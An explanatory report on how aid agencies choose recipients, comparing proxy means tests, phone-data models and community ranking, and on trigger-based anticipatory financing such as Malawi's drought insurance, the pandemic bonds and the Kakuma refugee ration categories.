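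Phone-based models also lose precision quickly. When the model or its phone data were 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which removed almost all of the advantage over choosing by area. But *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, estimates that training a model takes a few weeks, while a proxy means test usually takes many months or even years. It also warns that the method is much less useful where few people own phones or where some operators will not share their data.

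### Surveys, phones and neighbours compared

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing households in southern Bangladesh. The researchers worked with the charity GiveDirectly on a programme that paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar district. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest each method would have found.

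The proxy means test used 45 traits, such as roofing and family size. The phone model used 1,578 statistics on calls, texts, movement and data use. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met and ranked their neighbours by socioeconomic status. The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, the phone model 32% and the community meetings 26%. A lottery would have found 21%. The 52% is probably a best case, since the researchers fitted the test to fresh local data and did not have to leave out traits that people could easily misreport.

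Combining the methods did not help in Bangladesh, but in Afghanistan adding phone data to survey indicators improved the results, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026).

In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer compared three methods by using each to choose recipients of a new government transfer of about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned 318 villages to a proxy means test (105 villages), selection by the community (104) or a second formula designed to find households short of food (109). They interviewed 3,479 households before any recipients were chosen.

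Households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15% less per person than those chosen by communities, and 11% less than those chosen by the food formula. Their poverty rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of households chosen by communities. But the three methods were about equally good at finding households with little food, few possessions, low income or malnourished children. So the food formula had no clear advantage at the task it was built for, though the survey took place around harvest, when hunger is usually lowest.

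The raw error rates from these four countries are hard to compare because the programmes had room for different shares of the population. The next table instead compares each method with a lottery, showing how much the method reduced the share of places going to households above the cut-off. The Lebanese lottery figure is approximate and assumes that half of the families were below the $87 line.

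| Country and method | Misplaced by a lottery | Misplaced by the method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, registration records | about 50% | 31% | about 38% |
| Niger, proxy means test | 57% | 39% | 32% |
| Togo nationwide, proxy means test | 71% | 37% | 48% |
| Togo nationwide, phone model | 71% | 50% | 30% |
| Bangladesh, proxy means test | 79% | 48% | 39% |
| Bangladesh, phone model | 79% | 68% | 14% |
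| Bangladesh, community meetings | 79% | 74% | 6% |

Formulas based on household traits made between a third and a half fewer mistakes than a lottery. That is useful, but the formulas still leave out many poor families. The phone model did much better in Togo than in Bangladesh, probably because the Togolese test covered a whole country, with large differences in wealth, and excluded households without a matching phone number. The Bangladeshi test covered Cox's Bazar, a small area where most people are fairly poor, which makes them harder to rank.

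This problem is common where aid agencies work. The World Bank reviewed nearly 20 selection schemes in six countries in or near the Sahel. Most of the schemes were in very poor rural areas with little inequality. The Bank warned that even the most accurate method may choose households very similar to those it rejects.

In such places a lack of money excludes far more people than a bad formula does. About 85% of households in the Niger study were below the national poverty line, and the programme had room for about 43% of all households, so even a perfect method would have left out 49% of poor households. The proxy means test gave 6% of its places to households above the poverty line, so it left out about 52% of poor households. A lottery would have left out 57%.

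### Which kind of poverty to look for

All these tests count a choice as a mistake if the household's consumption was above the cut-off, but neighbours may use other criteria. In Bangladesh, the community meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a household headed by a widow or widower than a similar household with another head. Aiken and colleagues suggest that residents may know about hardships that a survey misses, or may care about things other than consumption. Some of the meetings' 74% error may therefore be a disagreement about who deserves help. But disagreement can't explain all of it. Neighbours' private ratings predicted consumption better than the public meetings did, so some knowledge seems to get lost in the discussion.

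One proposal would put such preferences into the formula itself. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance* (2022) keeps the weighted sum but sets the weights to match communities' rankings of households instead of their measured consumption. If villagers consistently rank widows as needier, widowhood gets a larger weight. The method adjusts for local leaders who favour their own circle. The authors illustrated the method with data from Burkina Faso and Indonesia but did not run a trial.

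Timing is a bigger problem for humanitarian agencies. A flood can impoverish a family overnight without changing its size, schooling or roof, the kinds of traits a proxy means test typically relies on. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?* simulated several methods on data that tracked the same households in Niger over time. A proxy means test was better at finding the persistently poor, while household economy analysis, which aid agencies in the Sahel commonly use to identify people at risk of seasonal hunger, was better at finding those who were only temporarily short of food. An agency that uses a welfare ministry's formula after a disaster may therefore select people who were already poor and miss those the disaster impoverished.

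### Whether better selection does more good

The Niger trial gives some support to the intuition that money does the most good when it goes to the poorest. Premand and Schnitzer surveyed households in about half of the villages three to five months after payments began, and found that the transfers had improved food security most among households chosen by the proxy means test. This was a short-term result, as the programme still had well over a year to run.

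In Kenya, by contrast, Haushofer (2022) and his co-authors found that choosing by deprivation alone was generally not the best policy, even for a planner who cares far more about the poor than about the rich. They used machine learning on data from a charity's cash transfers to predict who was most deprived and who would gain most from the money. Simpler statistical models could have led them to a different conclusion.

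The largest trial took place in Lebanon. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O’Connell and Achour, 2024) tested how the choice of a poverty measure affects who gets aid and what the aid achieves. In 2021 the UN agencies assigned each of the roughly 330,000 Syrian refugee households in their records to one of four groups by lottery. All four groups had the same budget, and the agencies used the same proxy means test to rank families within each district. The groups differed only in how the agencies divided the money among the country's 26 districts.

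One group divided the money according to how many families had low spending. Another counted food-insecure families, judged by how often they had to do things like skip meals. The third counted families with a poor diet, and the fourth used an index of deprivation covering health, schooling, shelter and other needs. Zahle, a district in a farming valley with low rents, received 15.6% of the money under the spending measure but only 4.9% under the food insecurity measure.

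The choice of measure made no difference to what about 65% of households received. The other 35% would have received more under some measures than others. A lottery decided which measure applied to them, so the researchers could compare similar families who received different amounts. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance in *Poverty measurement and the targeting of social protection programs* (Altındağ, Balcıoğlu and colleagues, 2022), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

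Each measure selected more of the families it was designed to identify. Under the spending measure, 46% of the families who received the most generous aid were food insecure, and under the food insecurity measure the figure was 13 percentage points higher. But eight months after payments began, average spending, food security, diet and general deprivation were about the same in all four groups. For most of these outcomes, the trial was large enough to rule out differences of more than 0.1 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

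The researchers also estimated what an extra million Lebanese pounds a month (about $66) did for the families that each measure favoured. Effects on the first three outcomes are in standard deviations, and a positive number is an improvement. A dagger marks results that are unlikely to be chance even after a correction for testing many outcomes:

| Measure that favoured the family | Spending | Food security | Diet | Chance of a child out of school |
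|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending | 0.21† | 0.15† | 0.16† | −7 points† |
| Food insecurity | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | +2 points |
| Poor diet | 0.17† | 0.03 | 0.10 | −9 points† |
| Deprivation index | 0.15† | 0.10† | 0.11† | −2 points |

Money sent to places with the most food-insecure families had no clear effect on their food security. In group discussions, these families described heavy debts and medical bills, which took up much of the cash. The trial shows that finding more hungry families does not guarantee a larger reduction in hunger, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.15 could be due to chance, so aid may not work any worse for the hungriest.

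The effect on schooling is the clearest difference between the measures. Lebanon had recently ended its fuel subsidies, and parents in remote areas could no longer afford their children's transport to school, so the cash paid for it. In cities, the obstacles were crowded schools and missing legal papers, which cash could not fix. No formula could have predicted this from registration records, because the subsidies ended during the programme.

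Location generally accounted for more of the variation in the effects of aid (28% to 36%) than the choice of poverty measure did (5% to 7%). Using the data that agencies normally have, the researchers could not predict which districts would benefit most. An agency might therefore learn more by asking why cash helps in one district and not in another than by refining its formula.

Neither the trial in Niger nor the one in Lebanon compared a formula with a lottery, so they cannot show how much benefit comes from targeting itself.

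### When a survey is worth its cost

Choosing more accurately also costs money that could have gone to families. In Bangladesh, a visit for the proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household and a community meeting $2.33, while scoring one more household with the phone model cost almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues calculated that in a $5 million programme that screened 100,000 households, each of 21,000 recipients would get $229 with the proxy means test and $236 with the phone model.

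To compare the two, the researchers used a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. By this measure, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect, free targeting, the phone model 45.1%, community meetings 38.8%, and a lottery 32.6%, so the better list was easily worth the $7 per recipient.

The result was different for Togo, where the researchers assumed a more typical survey cost of $4 per household and the phone model was more accurate. The phone model achieved 68.1% of the possible benefit, compared with 65.7% for the proxy means test. The Togolese data left out households without a matching phone number, and including them could reverse this small difference.

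The budget for each household an agency has to screen matters most. With a budget of $4 per household, even the cheap Bangladeshi survey would use almost a third of the money. Aiken and colleagues applied their estimates to the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. The proxy means test was better in 66 countries and the phone model in 10, whether they used the figures from Bangladesh or Togo. In the other 19, the result depended on which figures they used. These are simulations of how money would be distributed, and they assume that a dollar helps equally poor households equally. The Lebanese trial gives reason to doubt that assumption.

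The calculation also assumes that the data are recent. Governments often survey households only once every few years, which spreads the cost but makes the list less accurate. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year its data are out of date.

### Whether people accept the choice

A method can be accurate and still cause resentment. Surveys in three of these countries measured legitimacy in the sociological sense by recording what people thought of the selection. The surveys found no method that people prefer everywhere.

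In Niger, satisfaction was high with all three methods, and people who had received nothing tended to prefer the formulas. Villagers had practical reasons for this, even though a formula is harder to understand than a village meeting. Almost half thought that committee members might try to benefit themselves, and Premand and Schnitzer found that some members did try to manipulate the rankings. The programme limited the effect of this manipulation by averaging the results of three separate committees in each village.

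The result in Bangladesh was the opposite. In October 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,100 households in villages that had received both kinds of transfer. The share who called the selection fair was 35 percentage points higher for the community meetings than for the phone model, although the meetings had been worse at finding the poorest. Aiken and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The phone-based payments were about $300 per household and had arrived nine months before the survey, while the meeting-based payments were about $9 and had arrived two months before it. Almost nobody had explained the phone model to the households, whereas the meetings took place in front of them. The researchers also had not assigned the two methods at random, so the survey cannot separate dislike of algorithms from the effects of these differences.

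An earlier randomised trial in Indonesia, cited by Aiken and colleagues, found that people were more satisfied with community selection than with a proxy means test. Since the Niger trial was randomised too, their results probably differ because of real differences between the places, such as how much villagers trust their leaders or how well the organisers guard against favouritism.

People's opinions also depend heavily on whether they received aid. In a phone survey of about 1,900 refugee households in Lebanon, Altındağ and colleagues found that just over half were dissatisfied with how the agencies chose recipients, and around 40% thought the choice unfair. These shares did not differ clearly among the four poverty measures. But among families whose aid depended on the measure, an extra million Lebanese pounds a month reduced dissatisfaction by 41 percentage points from 69%, the share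 who called the selection unfair by 21 points from 50%, and the share who filed a complaint by 31 points from 42%. A lottery had decided which of these families got more, so those who did were no more deserving than the others.

An agency could therefore raise approval by giving more people something, without improving the selection. Complaint counts have the same weakness, because they rise when money runs short even if the formula makes no more mistakes than before. Still, even with the 21-point drop, many families who got more money thought the process unfair, and their objections are harder to dismiss as disappointment.

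Approval at a public meeting can be even less informative than a survey. In Niger, each village met to check the list of recipients before payments began, and villagers approved more than 99% of the households on it. Field staff reported that people tended not to object in front of their neighbours. Surveys also don't show how people will react when a score is used to take away aid they already depend on, as has happened in the Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya and in Jordan.

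Explaining a formula might make it more acceptable but less accurate, because some families will hide a motorcycle if they learn that it counts against them. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* points out that a complex model is harder to manipulate because people can't work out its logic. But that also means a mother can't find out why she was left out or whether the model made a mistake. To test how serious this conflict is, an agency could explain the phone model in a randomly chosen half of its villages. A year later, it could compare the two halves on how fair people think the model is and how well it still finds the poor.

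## The record of funds released by automatic triggers

An accurate list of poor households is of little use until the agency has money to send them. After a flood, officials normally inspect the area, raise funds and check which households lost something. As a result, WFP's cash often arrives two to three months late, according to *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025). A trigger scheme makes most of these decisions before the flood. Such schemes have worked well for river floods, which forecasters can predict. Two better-known schemes, one for drought in Malawi and one for epidemics, paid late or not at all. None of the schemes described here pays out for war.

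### How a trigger scheme is built

The designers choose a hazard, an indicator that tracks it and a threshold for that indicator. They also agree on a plan for when the indicator crosses the threshold, and someone sets aside the money to pay for it.

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the UN's 2020 scheme on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which had all five parts. The hazard was extreme river flooding, and the indicator was a forecast of the water at one gauging station. Under the plan, preparations would start at a first threshold, when forecasts gave a better than even chance, ten days ahead, of a flow normally seen once in five years. Payments would start at a second, when the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. WFP would then send vulnerable households about two weeks' worth of food spending through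 a mobile wallet. The money came from CERF, the UN's emergency fund.

Forecasts crossed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July. WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the station. In the 2019 floods, CERF's cash reached households 100 days after the peak.

Governments can also buy parametric insurance, which pays when a measured quantity such as rainfall crosses a threshold, without requiring proof of loss. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, write that parametric policies can pay within days or weeks. Ordinary insurance, which requires a loss assessment, typically takes months or even years.

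*Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis et al., 2026), which was funded by Google's philanthropic arm, credits AI with automating triggers so that aid can start instantly. AI may improve the forecast, but comparing a forecast with a threshold does not require AI, and the long delays in the cases below had other causes.

### Hits, misses and false payouts

No indicator matches people's losses exactly. This invented table shows how a drought trigger might perform over 40 seasons:

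| | Severe losses (10 seasons) | No severe losses (30 seasons) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger crossed | 6 hits | 3 false payouts |
| Trigger not crossed | 4 misses | 27 seasons with no payout due |

The four misses and three false payouts are the scheme's basis risk. Misses hurt the families who expected help. The funder bears the loss from a false payout, though in a poor district the cash will still buy food for people who need it.

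Lowering a trigger's threshold reduces missed droughts but can increase false payouts. Suppose a trigger releases $10 million each time, and does so in six of ten drought seasons and in three other seasons. The total is $90 million, of which $60 million arrives in droughts. A lower threshold might catch eight of the ten droughts but raise the number of false payouts from three to seven. If the total stays at $90 million, each of the 15 payouts shrinks to $6 million, and only $48 million arrives in droughts. Two more droughts are covered, but the payout for each of the other six falls by 40%. An insurer would also add its own costs and profit to the $90 million.

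A poorly chosen indicator can prevent a trigger from ever releasing funds. With British and World Bank support, Malawi once bought four years of drought cover whose payouts depended on a national average of drought conditions. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, the cover never paid out despite droughts, because good rain in one part of the country always offset the drought in another.

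### Malawi's drought insurance

For the 2015/16 season Malawi tried a different insurer, African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that covers governments through an affiliated company. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a chosen crop got enough water. It combines any shortfall with fixed data on how vulnerable people are to estimate how many the drought affected, then converts that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for a policy that would cover part of any modelled cost above $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million affected people. The maximum payout was $30 million.

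A severe drought followed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May the national assessment committee, which included UN agencies, counted 6.5 million people in need of food aid. Africa RiskView's estimate of the number affected was 20,594, or 0.3% of the official count, so no payout was due. The estimate also located all of them in two central districts, although field studies had found that the south was worst hit.

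The insurer, African Risk Capacity (2016), investigated and reported that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, but that the model assumed the wrong variety of maize. It assumed one that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, while many farmers had switched to one that takes 90. Slower-growing maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but the 90-day variety doesn't have time. Researchers at a university in Lilongwe found that about 60% of the maize was the short-season kind. Correcting for this raised the modelled number of people affected from 20,594 to about 2 million, well above the threshold.

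African Risk Capacity issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million to Malawi on 14 November 2016. The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi's plan had assumed a payout in May, so that food distribution could begin by August.

The payout was also small, at about $1.25 for each person in need, or 2% of the $395 million that the government and its partners estimated the response would cost. Even the maximum payout of $30 million would have covered less than 8%. Most of the policy's value therefore depended on paying early, but the money came about eight months late.

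The corrected figure of 2 million was still less than a third of the official 6.5 million. Reeves points out that the model left out rising food prices and the after-effects of the previous year's floods and drought, which had left many families with no reserves. Some of the 6.5 million were therefore hungry for reasons the policy did not cover. Official hunger counts also contain errors, but not errors close to a factor of 300.

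Who was responsible for the maize error is less clear. African Risk Capacity says that each country customises the model with its help, and the chair of its insurance company blamed inadequate checking of "national input data". According to Reeves, the insurer's own interim analysis suggested that the team had focused more on making the model reproduce past droughts than on what farmers were now planting. Hunger forecasting models tested only on old crises have the same weakness. ActionAid campaigns against this kind of insurance, and VOA reported that the insurer rejected the charity's findings. But both sides agree about the crop, the size of the payout and the fact that there was no payout at first.

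Other countries did better from the same insurer. In the insurer's first year, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal received $26 million after paying $8 million in premiums. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17 but later bought cover again. In August 2024 it received $11.2 million for another El Niño drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

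### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up a much more complicated scheme, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, after aid arrived late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover with insurance companies. If an epidemic met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. In return they received high interest, at 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard bank rate, depending on the class of bond (World Bank, 2017). Donor governments paid for the cover. According to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017), a Bank official said that if the scheme had existed in 2014, about $100 million could have been available by July, three months before money on that scale began to flow.

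The first big test of the World Bank's pandemic bonds was the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Strohecker, a Reuters journalist, reported that the bonds would pay $45 million at 250 deaths and another $45 million at 750. Artemis, an insurance-market news service, noted that confirmed deaths had passed 250 by December 2018. Almost 2,300 people eventually died. But Alloway (2020) explains in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* that the terms also required a growing death toll and at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. The outbreak stayed almost entirely inside Congo, so the bonds paid nothing.

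The facility also had a cash window, a pool of donor money that a committee could release at its discretion. The window paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The official who coordinated the facility said that it "has been operating the way it was designed to operate" (Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*). This was true, but it did not help the people of eastern Congo. Madhav and colleagues also find that the trigger worked as designed, and argue that the dispute should have been about the decision to insure only epidemics that cross borders.

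COVID-19 was plainly a cross-border epidemic, but the bonds still paid late. They could pay only once at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak. At least 250 people had to have died in countries eligible for World Bank lending, with 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries, and laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of cases. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company in Boston, also had to judge that cases in those countries were growing exponentially. The first check came 122 days into the outbreak, and Gulf Times reported that it led to no payout. In a report dated 16 April 2020, AIR found that the conditions had been met. The World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic five weeks earlier.

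The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the facility's $425 million, because most of the cover was for influenza. A coronavirus outbreak could release all of the riskier class ($150 million) but only a sixth of the safer one ($275 million). On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, an average of $3 million each. All of it had reached them by 30 September, more than five months after the trigger, and no trigger condition caused this second delay.

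The World Bank's main defence is that the money came early for its poorest member countries, which had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the trigger was met. But poor countries had few laboratories and tests, so their reported cases were a poor measure of how far the virus had spread. Madhav and colleagues point out that the lack of laboratories also makes a trigger based on confirmed cases slow in the places that most need it.

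Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, so they got back $1.83 for every dollar. This was partly luck. The bonds were due to expire in July 2020, so if the pandemic had begun a year later, the donors would have received nothing. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, arguing that attracting investors to the bonds "meant designing them to reduce the probability of payout". She told Alloway that the Bank already had billions in emergency funds it could have used without paying interest. The Bank did not renew the scheme.

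### Whether early cash helps

The Bangladesh payments of 2020 are the best-known example of funds released by an automatic trigger. Pople and colleagues evaluated whether the money helped, but their study was not a randomised trial. WFP had hired only one mobile wallet company, bKash, so people on its lists without a working bKash account got nothing. The researchers surveyed households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later, comparing 6,803 selected for the transfer with 2,235 that lacked such an account, mostly in the same villages.

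Children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher satisfaction with life. In a later, smaller survey, paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They also moved more people and animals to safety and lost fewer possessions. The two groups were similar in most respects, but the paid group was slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data from before the flood. People with working accounts may have been better organised in ways the survey could not detect.

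The same accident shows that a successful trigger can still leave people out. WFP reached 38,000 households by phone and paid 23,434 of them. Many of the rest were apparently just as poor and just as flooded, but did not have the mobile wallet needed to receive the money.

Because the comparison group received no cash from WFP, the study cannot show whether early money is better than late money. Christian and colleagues tested this with randomised trials in 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. Within each country, every household was due the same sum ($115 in Nepal, $41 in Bangladesh), and the timing was set by lottery among villages. In Bangladesh the early group was paid two days before the flood peaked and the main comparison group a month after it. In Nepal the "anticipatory" cash only began to arrive two days after the peak, about six weeks before the rest.

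When only the early group had been paid, the share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher in that group than in the late group, and its members were less depressed and more satisfied with life. These differences disappeared once the late group was paid. Early cash therefore spared families some hunger in the worst weeks and left them no worse off afterwards, a real but modest gain.

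In both trials, recipients were chosen before the flood, and the flood came each time, so the trials provide no evidence about what happens when a forecast is wrong and the cash goes to a valley that stays dry. An agency that waits until after a flood can see whose house is under water. Acting early is better when the forecast is right, but nobody can say whether it is better overall until researchers measure the advantage of waiting.

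Larger payments seem to have a different effect, helping households protect their property and livestock. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), written for the charity Mercy Corps, reviews the evaluations. In northeast Nigeria, a trial with 1,450 households compared $400 paid before a flood with $400 paid after it. The early payment did not clearly improve diets, but more of the families who received it reinforced their shelters and protected their belongings. In Mongolia, $236 before an extreme winter helped poorer herders keep enough animals to live on. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses, while three payments of $70 did not, probably because fodder and veterinary care have to be bought at once.

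Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people know what to do with it. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that no study was designed to test the effect of severity, and the countries differ in many other ways. Neither the Nigerian nor the Mongolian study followed families long enough to see whether the protected assets raised their later income.

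The newest case has the weakest evidence. In September 2025, forecasts of poor rains from Kenya's weather service triggered WFP's first payments in the country ahead of a drought. WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* says that it sent warnings to 460,000 people and three months of cash to 64,600 of them in Wajir and Marsabit counties. The rains were poor, as forecast. The share of households with an acceptable diet rose from 41% before the payments to 70% at the end, a far bigger change than in any of the trials. But WFP reports no comparison group, and families who have just received three months of cash can be expected to eat better whether or not it came early. The figures show that the money arrived and people bought food with it, but not how much worse the drought would have been without the payments.

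### Whether agreeing in advance prevents delay

Supporters also argue that triggers keep politics from delaying payment. Officials who can choose when to pay may wait for more evidence, for another donor to go first, or for a friendlier government in the affected country. Agreeing in advance to pay at a given threshold removes that choice. Madhav and colleagues describe this as "insulation from political pressures".

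Bangladesh offers some support for automatic triggers. Cash arrived before the flood peak in 2020, compared with 100 days after it in 2019. But some of that gain came from mobile wallets and existing lists of households, which would have made any payment faster. Kenya offers a different kind of support. WFP's funding there fell by 35% in 2025, and the agency stopped ordinary relief for drought-affected Kenyans in April, but the money set aside for the forecast drought was still there in September.

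That protection has a drawback that is missing from the political argument. Money reserved for a drought cannot easily go to people who are already hungry for another reason, even if their need is greater. In June and July, for example, WFP had cut food rations for refugees in Kenya to 32% of a minimum diet. An advance agreement that prevents officials from delaying for bad reasons also makes it impossible for them to change their minds when the change is justified.

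Automatic triggers also shift political decisions to an earlier stage, when the terms are set. For the pandemic bonds, the World Bank wanted money to flow quickly, investors wanted it to flow rarely, and the countries that would receive it had little say in the terms. In the African scheme, governments choose how much cover to buy, so a finance ministry short of cash can choose less protection months before anyone goes hungry. The rural Malawians whom Reeves interviewed had never heard of their country's insurance policy, though they could have told the modellers which maize they were growing.

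An agreed threshold did not end argument in Malawi either. African Risk Capacity confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing a refusal to pay. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer had turned down a request for a review, so the government took its case to the board. In September 2016 the finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, half the eventual sum, which suggests they were bargaining. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed for a payout to protect the reputation of climate insurance. African Risk Capacity denied negotiating and said it had only corrected the crop assumption. Germany, one of its main funders, insisted publicly that the case should not become a precedent for renegotiating payouts.

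Germany's argument was reasonable, because an insurer that pays whenever a client complains loudly enough is giving discretionary aid and charging a premium for it. But without the override, Malawi would have received nothing because of a mistake about seeds. In Congo, too, the automatic part of the facility paid nothing for Ebola, and all the money came from the committee, on which Australia, Germany and Japan held all the votes. A sensible compromise would be to agree on the review in advance along with the threshold, with a short deadline, a list of errors that count and a reserve to cover payouts the trigger missed. If reviewers could add a payout but not cancel one, nobody could use the review to delay payment.

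Even with a trigger, releasing money can also require other permissions. African Risk Capacity releases money only after it has approved the government's plan for spending it. Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* reports that the Ethiopian Red Cross sent early cash to 24,835 households when forecasts pointed to drought in Ethiopia in late 2024, but it did so in response to a government request. A government that did not want to admit to a drought could presumably have chosen not to make the request.

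The main limit of triggers is that they apply only to money already set aside. WFP reports that its early payments reached 1.3 million people in 13 activations in 2024. That is a small fraction of the people it feeds. Donors can still delay all other funding, and they have sometimes done so after clear warnings of famine.

The political argument is weakest for war, where officials have the most reasons to delay. Insurance contracts often exclude war. The Nigerian trial took place in a region with an armed conflict, but the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* makes clear that the trial was about floods. Humphrey and Kurtz report that in Somalia in 2021, herders who knew drought was coming hesitated to move their animals, partly because they might run into fighting on the way.

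One reason for the gap is that a militia commander can change his behaviour in response to a payout rule, whereas rainfall is unaffected by it. If a scheme paid out when food prices doubled in a besieged town, the people running the siege would control the indicator and might well take a share of whatever the money bought. A scheme could avoid some of this by using indicators that are harder to fake, such as the number of newly displaced people arriving across a border. It would then release money on time for the people who had escaped, but those still in the town would need someone to negotiate with the commander, which a preset threshold cannot do.

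## What happened when scoring systems decided who received aid

Triggers release new money, whereas aid agencies in the Kakuma and Kalobeyei refugee settlements in north-western Kenya used a ranking to cut food aid to people who already depended on it. About 308,000 people lived there at the end of 2025. Until August of that year, all residents had received the same amount of food aid.

A full ration, which WFP calls the minimum food basket, is worth about $20 per person a month. Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all* reports that the United States had funded roughly 70% of WFP's budget in the camp. When donors cut their aid, WFP stopped cash transfers in June 2025 and lowered everyone's ration to 32% of the basket, the smallest in the history of Kenya's refugee operation. Two months later it introduced "differentiated assistance", which sorts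 households into four categories.

### How the households were sorted

The data came mainly from the Enhanced Single Registry, Kenya's national database for welfare programmes, in which a government secretariat registered the refugees in April 2025. In a June brief, WFP (2025) reported 102,177 registered households with 510,885 people in Kakuma, Kalobeyei and Dadaab, the country's other large refugee complex. That is exactly five people per household, so the second figure is presumably an estimate. WFP's May brief, on ReliefWeb, had given 138,056 households and 828,331 people, more people than the camps held. The two counts differ by about 36,000 households, so it was unclear how many families the registration had missed.

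WFP and UNHCR used the registry to refine the categories. According to the World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026), the criteria came from 18 months of discussions in which more than 6,000 refugees described what separates households that can meet their basic needs from those that cannot. The agencies also drew on business and licensing records, employment data, arrival dates, and information on the traders who accepted WFP's vouchers.

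The system probably applied a set of rules to records, since neither WFP nor the World Bank describes a predictive model or a set of weights. Such rules would put a child-headed household in Category 1, for example, and an established trader in Category 4. Refugees who knew the rules could check them against their own lives, but several said that nobody had explained the criteria. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) calls the sorting "data-driven and evidence-based" but acknowledges that measuring refugees' poverty remained difficult without individual socioeconomic surveys.

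This table shows the share of people in each category and the ration, as a percentage of the minimum food basket:

| Category | Share of people | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 29% | 40% | 60% |
| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3: partially self-reliant | 16% | nothing | 20% |
| 4: self-reliant | 4% | nothing | nothing |

The remaining 11% had no category because the exercise had not reached them, in some cases because they had moved away. In August, WFP fed only people in Categories 1 and 2, who numbered 512,887 across all the camps, or 69% of the population (WFP, 2025). About 230,000 people received nothing, roughly 100,000 of them in Kakuma and Kalobeyei.

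### Equal shares or the worst-off first

In allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, the Oxford researchers Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck argue that WFP should have kept equal rations. Nearly everyone in Kakuma is poor, they write, and families with a little more are expected to share it. So feeding a family that could have managed without aid wastes little, while wrongly cutting off a family can lead to deaths. Accurate sorting also requires continual surveys, checks and appeals, which take money that could buy food. None of the refugees they interviewed supported the new system, whatever their category.

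The agencies base their case on the same shortage. An orphan caring for younger siblings may have no income apart from aid, so a ration that is too small for everyone does the most harm to people like her. WFP says the categories allowed it to restore higher rations for those most in need. Giving priority to those people follows the principle of impartiality.

The August rations averaged 19.6% of a full ration per person across the whole population. If WFP had divided the same food equally, everyone would have received about what Category 2 did, which was 20% of a ration, worth $4 a month. In effect, the sorting moved $4 a month from each of the 31% of people who got nothing to the 29% in Category 1.

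Suppose that a person in Category 1 has no other food, and a person who was cut off can find $4 worth a month without aid. Putting the worst-off first gives the first person $8 worth of food and leaves the second with $4, while equal shares reverse those amounts. If the second person can find more than $4 worth, the poorer of the two is better off when the worst-off come first. If the second person finds less, the poorer is better off with equal shares. A family of six would have to find $24 worth a month to reach that threshold, which a successful trader could easily do but an unemployed single mother might not.

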